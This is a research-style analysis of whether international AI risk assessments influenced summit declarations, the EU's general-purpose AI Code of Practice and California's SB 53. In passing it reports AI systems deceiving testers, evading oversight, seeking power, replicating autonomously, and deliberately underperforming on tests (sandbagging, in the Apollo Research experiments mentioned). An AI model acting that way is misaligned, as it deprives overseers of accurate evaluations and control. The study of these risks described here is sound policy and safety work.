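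The summit text could have drawn on the interim edition, which came out shortly before the summit and which governments' representatives had seen in draft before that. But governments were already discussing both risks. At Bletchley six months earlier, they had recognised dangers ranging from easier bioweapons to the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. A US executive order of October 2023 had singled out models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human control through deception. The most distinctive phrase in the two paragraphs, "autonomous replication and adaptation", comes from model testing, and was introduced in 2023 by researchers at the organisation now called METR.

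The interim edition also covered many other risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and bias, so it can't explain why the ministers picked these two. More probably, the ministers' drafters and the Report's writers drew on the same circle of researchers, companies and safety institutes. The interim edition may have made the two paragraphs easier to agree on, but neither cites it.

The ministers' position also resembles the Report's in tone, though more faintly. They wanted more empirical data on some risks but also "proactive measures" against capabilities that could prove severe, a tension the Report calls the evidence dilemma. Careful officials could easily have reached that position without the Report.

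The ministers set out a concrete plan for these risks but did not link it to the Report. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

### Paris, February 2025

The first full edition of the Report came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris, as the Seoul ministers had asked. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention it. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also reaffirmed their commitment to create a new assessment body, the Independent International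 Scientific Panel on AI.

The lists of signatories overlap heavily, so a different set of countries is unlikely to be the explanation. Of the 27 countries that had resolved in Seoul to advance future reports, 21 signed the Paris statement. So did eight of the ten that had promised to use such assessments in their policies. Britain and the United States were the two that did not sign.

The Report was already absent from a draft that the Council of the EU (2025) circulated under the same title on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The cover note mentions only "a minor update in the title", so the previous version presumably left the Report out too. Negotiators therefore did not remove it from this text during the final talks in Paris, although an earlier draft could still have included it.

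The same comparison shows that one sentence was cut. The 7 February draft said that participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This very probably refers to the summit's own working group on governance, led by officials from the French and Indian governments. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to draw up such a map. The final statement does not mention it. If a mention of the organisers' own project could be cut in the last few days, the Report's absence from the statement is poor evidence of what anyone thought of its science.

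### How Paris received the Report

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the sharpest complaint. He writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the Report to "a back room", while presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. He says delegates heard from the opening address onward that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He had come to Paris expecting the organisers to respect the process begun at Bletchley, and he says he misjudged the political mood. He has a stake in the matter, but his description is specific enough that other participants could contradict it if it were wrong.

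Laura Caroli's account in *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, is milder than his but mostly consistent with it. She found Bengio "omnipresent at the side events", which numbered around 100 over some ten days. People evidently discussed the Report a good deal in Paris, but mostly away from the leaders. The signatories mention safety several times, if briefly, so Caroli goes too far when she writes that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

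A short unsigned note from AI for Good, the UN telecommunication agency's programme on beneficial AI, calls the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". According to the note, China's former ambassador to London suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read"). That complaint may deserve more attention than it usually gets, because heads of government had less than two weeks to absorb a very long document.

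According to Caroli, the French government wanted a wider agenda so that it could present AI as an opportunity, attract investment and bring in the Global South. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with Bletchley's cap of 100 people from 30 countries, and France announced investments of more than €109 billion. Singh and Verdier say that their group deliberately took "a broad lens", covering everything from technical standards to public policy, with safety frameworks as one element. The statement's priorities are similarly broad. They include access, competition, jobs and the environment, and "safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in the priority that describes what AI should be.

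This is a defensible way to run a meeting of 100 countries, most of which have no company building frontier models, but it doesn't fully explain why the Paris signatories didn't mention the Report. They chose to write about the environment and intellectual property, and could have cited the January 2025 edition on both, since it covered environmental impacts and copyright.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, and neither is known to have done so because of the Report. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Caroli reports that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites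 a newspaper report that they had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations, though the last two stayed in. None of these reported demands concerned the Report, which was already missing from the draft of 7 February.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The second full edition of the Report appeared on 3 February 2026, 16 days before the date on the New Delhi declaration. In the text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments named neither the Report nor the UN panel. The list of endorsers has 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul commitment to future reports, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

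The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the assessments' subject, with the remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". That remark is too general to show whether the assessments influenced it. The signatories also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" without naming any. In Seoul, by contrast, the leaders had noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies pledged to publish how they would measure their models' risks.

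Most of what the governments agreed on in New Delhi is in side documents, all of them voluntary:

- a charter on wider access to AI resources
- a collection of successful uses of AI
- a network of scientific institutions
- a platform for exchanging knowledge about social empowerment
- principles and playbooks on workforce training and energy-efficient systems
- the Trusted AI Commons, which gathers technical tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note

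An assessment that reviews safeguards would be an obvious input to the Trusted AI Commons. The governments made no such connection in the declaration.

The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated 10 February, a week after the second edition came out. It is already a revised version and names neither assessment, and almost all its differences from the final text are in grammar and punctuation. Neither the second edition's first two weeks in public nor the Report team's presence in New Delhi changed the declaration's substance between the two versions. The drafters had had other opportunities to refer to the assessments, since the first full edition had been available for a year and the UN panel had existed on paper since August 2025.

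Few government documents cite research, so a missing citation usually means little. This one means somewhat more, because ministers in the same series of summits had named the Report in 2024, and its writers had timed an edition for New Delhi. Even so, the omission is evidence about what 90 governments could agree to print, and doesn't show what their officials had read. The need for agreement probably explains much of the decline in mentions.

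### Geneva, July 2026: the panel's presentation

The Global Dialogue gave the UN panel a better platform than any summit had given the Report. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel spoke right after the opening ceremony, before any government, and every chair had a copy of its report.

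The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-generated transcript of the session, records how the co-chairs handled the ban on policy advice. Bengio said the report made no specific recommendations and told delegates that this "will be your role to play". He then gave his own opinion that AI's current path is "seriously dangerous" and that member states needed to wake up. Ressa described the findings as what all 40 members could agree on, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She asked ministers not to wait for certainty, and the presentation ended with the words "Please act."

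Ressa also chose three cases for an audience of politicians. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". An AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in one of the world's most secure operating systems, an ability equally useful for repairing and attacking software. A 14-year-old boy had died after months of conversation with a chatbot.

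Some of the panel's other speakers came close to recommending policy. The speaker for the security group said the world needed "rapid coordinated international standards". The speaker for the human rights and democracy group said governance must reach the design of the systems that select and amplify content, because removing individual posts is not enough. Requests like these are much easier to trace than a general warning.

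### What the UN's chief and national leaders did with the report

António Guterres made the most direct use of the report. He told delegates that "the science carries three warnings", about AI's speed, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. His claim that a machine-made lie can now persuade as well as the truth matches a finding that the panel's human rights group presented the same morning. However, he was not a neutral reader of the report, because he had recommended the panel's members for appointment.

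His proposals draw less on the panel's work than his speech might suggest. He had launched one of them, an initiative to make companies disclose the environmental footprint of their AI, about two weeks earlier, before the report came out. Another, a ban on autonomous weapons, lies outside the panel's civilian mandate. His new AI Child Safety Pledge fits the panel's findings on child safety much better, but G7 leaders had already adopted commitments on the same subject in mid-June, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Much of this looks like symbolic use, in which new evidence supports a programme already under way.

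National leaders made less use of the report. Of the first five to speak, from Estonia, El Salvador, Georgia, Libya and Luxembourg, only Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, mentioned it. He thanked the panel for a "useful report" that would help politicians make the right choices. The report was only five days old, so some of the other speeches were probably written before it came out. Georgia's president warned of concentrated power and existential risks without citing the panel, so shared themes alone don't show that a speech drew on an assessment.

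The American and European statements had different priorities. The United States took part at working level. According to Tanner and colleagues, its speaker, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the preservation of liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission argued that governments need a trustworthy, independent scientific baseline and cautioned them against competing to lower their standards. In effect, he supported the panel's function but did not endorse any particular finding.

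Many other governments cared most about access to the technology. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, identifies access and the capacity to govern it as the recurring theme on which delegations might deliver something. Tanner and colleagues report that in six months of earlier consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

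### The co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue's only common text is an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They released it on 8 September 2026, according to NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It records the co-chairs' view of the discussion and binds nobody. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's office for digital technologies, gives their four areas of "emerging convergence":

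1. AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can benefit.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

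The co-chairs may have been optimistic in listing human rights as a point of agreement. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights in their statements, while Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The analysis concludes that a global approach based on human rights divides governments. The co-chairs may have included human rights because nobody opposed them.

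The four areas of convergence refer to risks only in general terms. They do not mention models that deceive their testers or the lack of technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions, both of which Bengio had emphasised. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the press release for the report, in which he said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

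The co-chairs wrote that countries should build "capacity, not access alone", but this is very weak evidence that they drew on the panel. Two of the panel's working groups had told delegates almost the same thing, that access to AI is not the same as benefit, and Tanner and colleagues list a similar point among the report's findings. However, governments had ranked capacity-building first in consultations held before the report existed, and UN officials had been using this language for years, so the co-chairs would very likely have written something similar without the panel.

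Better evidence comes from people who followed the meetings. In a private discussion on 23 July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said the panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis extending "beyond capacity-building into safety and security". They also thought international forums were converging on a common set of risks, partly because of the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. This is what conceptual use would look like, but the remarks are anonymous impressions given two weeks after the event. Others in the same discussion found the Dialogue abstract and its path forward unclear.

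Bengio also briefed a high-level meeting of the Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) identifies him as the panel's co-chair, although he was speaking for himself. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. At the same meeting, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for accurate and rapid incident reporting. Neither man was presenting a finding of the panel, and if governments set up such a system, it will be hard to say whose idea it was.

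### Which governments back which assessment?

Governments can support an assessment without accepting its conclusions, whether by nominating experts, voting for it, paying for it or signing a text that names it. The table leaves out two decisions that UN members adopted by consensus, the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and the resolution of August 2025 that created the UN panel.

| Government | The Report | The UN panel |
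|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed both Seoul texts in 2024; not among the countries named in the 2026 edition | Did not sign the Paris statement; requested a recorded vote on the members in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Commissioned it, signed both Seoul texts, helps run the secretariat | Did not sign the Paris statement |
| China | Attended the Seoul summit but signed neither text | Signed the Paris statement |
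| European Union | Signed both Seoul texts and nominates a representative | Signed the Paris statement; called in Geneva for an independent scientific baseline |
| France | Signed both Seoul texts | Signed the Paris statement as host |
| India | Signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed the Paris statement as co-chair |

The American position changed most. In May 2024, under President Biden, the United States joined the small group that intended to let such assessments guide their policies. By February 2026 the Report no longer listed it among the governments that nominated experts, and that month it asked for the recorded vote on the UN panel's members. A week later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither the Report nor the panel.

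This is a clear withdrawal of formal support, but it is weak evidence of how American officials judge the findings. A government can agree with a scientific panel about cyberattacks and still object to the UN as a forum, or to anything that might lead to international regulation. Likewise, China signed the Paris commitment to create the panel, but that did not mean it accepted any of the panel's later conclusions.

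### The next opportunities

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs, according to NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue and has started publishing short thematic briefs between its reports. Tanner and colleagues list the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as planned subjects.

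The Dialogue's New York session, unlike the one in Geneva, could lead to an agreed text. If governments agree on the "common understandings" planned for the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, anyone will be able to compare the drafts with the panel's reports and see whether a finding was kept. The first co-chairs recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so the text could still be very general. The General Assembly has also guaranteed the panel a longer life than the Dialogue, whose mandate covers no sessions after New York.

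The next AI summit will be in Geneva, seven weeks after the New York session. Switzerland, the host, was one of the 27 countries that resolved in Seoul to advance future reports on AI risk.

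## Did the Report shape the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

The EU's Code of Practice has a legal purpose that summit declarations lack. It also suits process tracing unusually well, because the drafters published three drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes. Bengio, the Report's chair, led one of the working groups. The drafts show that the drafters used the Report, which two of the drafts mention by name, but they don't show that the final rules would have been different without it.

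### What the companies have to do

Only one of the Code's three chapters, the one on safety and security, deals with the Report's main subject. It applies to models that the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". In practice these are the largest models, because the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. Before it puts a model on the market, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It also protects the model from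 theft, makes particular managers responsible for risk, and reports serious incidents. It sends the Framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

Much of this is procedure, on which the Report gives no advice. Its influence is more likely to show in the parts that depend on science: the list of risks every company must examine, the list of things that can cause those risks, and a passage on what to do when the evidence is incomplete.

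### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office appointed outside experts to chair four working groups, three of which wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, whose job included identifying the risks. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance inside companies. They started in October 2024. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and also held workshops with the companies. The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but it came out ten weeks late.

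| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | European Parliament approves the AI Act, including recital 110 |
| May 2024 | Interim edition of the Report |
| November 2024 | First draft of the Code, with six risks |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with five risks |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition of the Report |
| March 2025 | Third draft, with four risks |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, with four risks |

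Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph in the Act that lists examples of systemic risk, fails the hoop test. Parliament approved it two months before the interim edition appeared, so the Report can't be its source. The Code passes because the interim edition had been public for half a year when the first draft came out. Ideas from the full edition could also have reached the drafters before its publication in January 2025, because Bengio knew what would be in it. The EU also had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government's copy of that edition, so ideas could have reached the drafters that way too.

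### Where the drafters named the Report

In the opening statement of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs credited the literature on AI governance, "international approaches" and the experience of their working groups. They did not name the Report there or beside their list of risks. They asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

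The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission published on 19 December, lists ten considerations that the drafters said they had used to pick the risks. One of them, "coverage", is whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognise a risk. The drafters' examples were the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, the interim edition of the Report, the interim report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

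This passage is the best evidence in the drafts that the Report influenced the list, because the drafters name the Report as something they used to choose the risks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The drafters published most of the list a month before the criteria, so they may have worked out some of the criteria afterwards. One of the drafters was also the Report's chair. Requiring that the Report cover a risk could hardly have kept anything off the list, since the interim edition discussed more than a dozen risks, including job losses and copyright infringement. A risk already in the G7 code would have qualified even if the Report had never existed.

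The coverage test lasted less than three months. The drafters removed it in the third draft, along with the other practical considerations, explaining that these might change and might depend on each company's circumstances. The full edition of the Report had been out for about six weeks by then, so they could have kept the test and replaced its reference to the interim edition.

The same draft did, however, use the full edition to define terms. Its glossary says that "fully open" follows the Report's definition, under which a developer must publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its full code, its training data and its documentation, with no restrictions on use. It also says that "open-weight", which requires only the weights to be public, matches the Report's term.

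The draft required companies to give outside researchers free access to their models for safety studies. Under these definitions, a company could meet this requirement by making its model fully open, but not by publishing only the weights. The drafters could instead have used the definition of open-source AI published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. That definition does not require developers to release all their training data, so choosing the Report's definition made it harder for companies to meet the requirement by opening their models.

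This is a clear but small case of instrumental use, and it did not last. Samwald and colleagues left both entries out of the final glossary. Under the final text, a company knows enough about another developer's model if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.

In the final text, the drafters say they chose the specified risks "taking into account international approaches", a phrase from the Act, but don't say there which approaches they mean. When looking for new risks, companies must consider not only their own research but also relevant information from the AI Office, from the EU's own scientific panel of independent experts (not the UN panel), and from any initiative the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The drafters give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative.

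### From six risks to four

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
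| Manipulation | Listed with persuasion and disinformation | Listed | Listed, with a narrower definition | Listed, with a broader definition |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | One of several risks to consider | An example that companies must draw on |

Discrimination is the most important risk dropped from the list, and the Report's coverage doesn't account for its removal. Both editions then available covered bias, so discrimination would have stayed if the list had followed the Report. The drafters gave a legal reason in the third draft. They had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires, and they thought other parts of the Act and other EU laws, such as the data protection regulation, dealt better with the rest.

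The digital rights group CDT disagreed, pointing out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that recital 110 explicitly mentions discrimination and harm to privacy. The drafters then partly reversed their position. In the final text, companies must draw on a set of examples that includes both when they list the risks their model might pose, but neither is among the four risks that every company has to assess.

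Seven months later, Bengio's team dropped bias from the second edition of the Report. That edition and the Code concentrate on much the same dangers, but the Code's list came first. If either document influenced the other, the Code influenced the Report, though the people who worked on both may simply have reached the same view of what matters.

The Report could also be wrongly credited for the name "loss of control". The drafters changed it to "loss of human oversight" in December and changed it back in March. The full edition of the Report, which has a section called "Loss of control", came out between those two drafts, so an investigator who had only those drafts could easily credit the Report. However, the first draft had already used the name, and the drafters said they restored it because stakeholders found it clearer.

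The second draft stopped listing automated AI research as a separate risk, before the full edition of the Report came out. This was probably because, as the drafters explained in that draft, a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves. The draft moved the ability to automate research to a list of capabilities, and included the danger that it might lead to uncontrolled development under loss of human oversight.

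The definition of manipulation moved away from the Report for a time. In the first draft, it covered disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media, which are close to the subjects in the Report's section on the manipulation of public opinion. In March the drafters redefined manipulation as distorting people's behaviour so that they take harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. They referred to the Commission's guidelines on the AI practices that the Act prohibits, and the new wording closely follows the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. The final text adds "beliefs" and "large populations", which brings the definition back towards public opinion. The drafters could have taken this from the Report, but they could also have taken it from recital 110, which is concerned with democracy too.

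### Where the six risks came from

The Act already contained a similar list of risks, so the original list could have come from there or from the Report. Recital 110 lists the risks that "international approaches" have so far identified as needing attention: problems of control, chemical and other weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and discrimination, and disinformation. Each of the six risks in the first draft has a counterpart there, although "training other models" is a loose match for automated AI research. The Act also instructs the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it supports the drafting of codes.

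Recital 110 in turn takes most of this from the G7 code of October 2023, in places almost word for word. The G7 countries wrote about how AI can lower "barriers to entry" for developing weapons, and about cyber capabilities that enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". Both expressions reappear in the recital, and Samwald and colleagues' final list of risks also includes "barriers to entry", "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use". The recital's warning about a "chain reaction" is reflected in the final text's description of risks that set off others. This language can be traced from the G7 to the Act to the Code without going through the Report.

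The Report does not appear to have been the main source for the Code, because the Code's drafters never adopted its best-known contribution, the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the final text they sort risks by whether they threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, categories that come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also describe loss of control differently. The 2025 edition of the Report describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Code's description is based on whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is easier for a company to test.

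Two phrases in the early drafts do suggest the Report's influence. The first draft describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as "dual-use science risks", and the interim edition has a section titled "dual use science risks". But the British government had used the same heading in a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, and the drafters dropped the phrase in December. The other phrase is "single points of failure", meaning that many services could fail together if they all rely on a few models. The interim edition has a section on this, and the phrase first appears in the second draft, which also names the interim edition, so the timing fits rather well. However, the phrase is common in engineering, and it was no longer on the list by March.

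The overlap between the Report and the Code is therefore poor evidence of influence. The Code's drafters would probably have listed cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation whether they had worked from the Report or only from recital 110.

### Company practice and lobbying

The chapter's central idea, a published framework that defines in advance when a model would be too dangerous, comes from the companies and governments that met in Seoul. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, the companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below those thresholds. Under the first draft of the Code, companies would define a tier at which risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards, and the conditions under which they would stop. Both texts use "intolerable",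 a fairly distinctive word, though the Code's drafters later changed it to "unacceptable". In the third draft, they cited the Seoul commitments by name to support a rule requiring companies to explain whether outsiders have a say in their decisions.

Some companies had such frameworks even earlier. OpenAI's, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The Code's final list is nearly the same. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 added machine-learning research, which resembles the automated AI research in the Code's first draft. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told a panel in New Delhi that many companies were already complying with many of the Code's risk-reduction measures, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *How the EU’s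 GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). One would expect this if the drafters had started from what the companies did.

The drafters were also willing to credit outside work. Their third draft required protection against theft at a security level defined by the think tank RAND, and it named technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the American standards agency NIST. Since they credited these sources, their use of the Report for only two definitions suggests that it had little influence on the rest of the text. The Report may have been less useful to them because it describes how well safeguards work and does not set a standard that a company can meet.

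The drafters say they made many of the later changes in response to feedback from companies and other groups. Between December and March, they dropped a fixed six-month cycle for repeating risk assessments, delayed the requirement for companies to find outside assessors until November 2025, and removed a review of whether each company had followed its own framework. They attributed the last change to stakeholders, particularly providers, who feared paperwork that would do little to reduce risk. None of these arguments depends on a finding in the Report.

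Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to the list of risks in the first draft. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that putting so much effort into these categories would leave fewer resources for risks "more grounded in recent evidence", and it urged the drafters to reconsider their whole approach. The drafters kept the categories it criticised, except discrimination. The Report may have helped them defend this choice, because a drafter accused of worrying about speculative dangers could answer that an international group of scientists also took those dangers seriously. Such symbolic use would probably leave no trace in the drafts.

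### What can make a model dangerous

Besides the risks themselves, Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of risk. These include capabilities, such as long-term planning or evading human oversight; tendencies, such as seeking power or producing false information; and the model's surroundings, such as the tools it can use and the number of its users. The Report discusses most of these subjects, and its writers had read much of the same research.

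An older paper is a more likely source of the capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published in 2023, names cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). All of these have close counterparts in the Code's first draft, several in nearly the same words. The co-authors included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, who could have proposed the list without relying on the Report.

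The timing of one later addition is more consistent with the Report's influence. In March the drafters added a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" to the list of capabilities. The full edition of the Report, which came out in January, discusses models' awareness of their own situation. But the drafters could also have got the idea from experiments that the testing organisation Apollo Research had published in December, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests. Specialists discussed those experiments widely that winter, so the addition is only weak evidence that the Report influenced the drafters.

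### The precautionary recital

The closest match in spirit is between the Report's "evidence dilemma" and a recital on the precautionary principle, which both concern decisions that can't wait for complete evidence. The recital's final version says the principle is important for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because the data are missing or poor. It concludes that companies should consider where current trends in AI research and adoption are heading when they identify risks.

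The recital appeared in the second draft, a month before Bengio's team published the phrase "evidence dilemma". The Report could still have influenced it, since Bengio worked on both texts, but the recital has an obvious source in EU law. The drafters cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which makes precaution a principle of environmental policy, and European regulators have applied that principle for decades. The part about extrapolating trends is not in the treaty and is closer to the Report's reasoning, but it also follows from the first draft's requirement that companies forecast when their models will become dangerous.

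The Code also calls for precaution, whereas the Report leaves governments to choose between acting and waiting. Someone who learned of this dilemma from the Report could have made either choice.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. No evidence has emerged that it has used either the Report or the UN panel's preliminary report to enforce them. However, it has had this power for only four months, and much of the relevant paperwork is confidential. A company could cite the Report in the literature review that the Code recommends, and the AI Office could rely on it in a reply, without the public seeing either document.

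The public information suggests where an assessment could be useful. The Commission runs a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, where participants discussed how to predict when models will reach dangerous levels of capability. One suggestion was to combine the companies' own estimates into a single estimate for the industry. An outside assessment of how fast capabilities are growing would be a sensible check on that estimate, because the companies have an interest in the result.

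The AI Office could also endorse the Report as a source that companies must consult when they look for new risks. That would be imposed use, and far easier to trace than any use of the Report in the drafting so far. The Code's next revision will be another opportunity. The drafters recommended in March 2025 that the AI Office review the Code every two years, and the UN panel, which did not exist when they wrote it, could contribute.

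### Verdict

The grades use the five-level scale of evidence, on which 1 is a mention and 5 is a demonstrated change in policy.

| Part of the rules | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 of the AI Act | Parliament approved it before the interim edition came out | Ruled out |
| List of risks | The second draft names the interim edition as one of four benchmarks, but the Act already contained the risks | 2 |
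| Definition of "fully open" | The third draft adopts the Report's definition | 4 for the draft, nothing in the final text |
| Sources of risk | The list closely resembles a paper from 2023 | No evidence found |
| Precautionary recital | The drafters cited the EU treaty | No evidence found |
| Frameworks and risk thresholds | The drafts follow the Seoul commitments and company practice | No evidence found |
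| Enforcement by the AI Office | Four months of largely confidential work | No evidence found |

The final chapter as a whole earns a 2. The Report probably contributed in Mayne's looser sense, since the drafters consulted it and it supported choices they were already inclined to make. It probably fails the stricter test of whether the rules would have been different without it, because the Act, the G7 code and the companies' frameworks would have led competent drafters to much the same four risks.

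Working-group minutes or interviews with drafters who had no part in the Report could change this grade. The most useful question for those drafters is why discrimination was removed from the list while manipulation was kept, because the Act mentions both and the published explanation covers only discrimination.

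## Have the assessments changed national laws?

Outside the EU, the best-documented link between the Report and a law is in California, which is a US state rather than a country but is home to many leading AI companies. Staff of the state legislature quoted the Report on the first page of an analysis of SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A little of the Report's wording also appears in the law's opening findings, but there is no good evidence that any duty in the law depends on the Report. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the Report's secretariat, but Parliament has not passed a law on frontier AI.

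| Document | Does it name the Report? | For which claims? | Does a legal duty depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Report, June 2025 | Yes, 11 times, all in its introduction | Capabilities, risks and the evidence dilemma | It is not a law, and its recommendations rest mostly on other work |
| Committee analysis of SB 53, July 2025 | Yes | The evidence dilemma, types of risk, AI agents, cyberattacks, loss of control | No |
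| SB 53, September 2025 | Not in its findings or its duties for developers | One finding repeats the Report's wording on risks | No |
| British committee report, November 2026 | Not in its summary or opening paragraphs, which don't name the UN panel either | None there | There is no law yet |

### California commissions its own report

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate large AI models. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safeguards in place before training a very large model, hire auditors and answer to a new state board. Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He set up a working group to provide one.

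The group's leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. They released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in March 2025 and the final text on 17 June. The California Report takes no position on any particular bill, but it does recommend policies, which Bengio's team is not allowed to do. Readers can therefore compare its proposals with the law that followed.

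### The 11 citations

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy says that its descriptions of what AI can do and how it might cause harm "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report. Its main text mentions the international report by name 11 times.

| What they use it for | Mentions |
|---|---|
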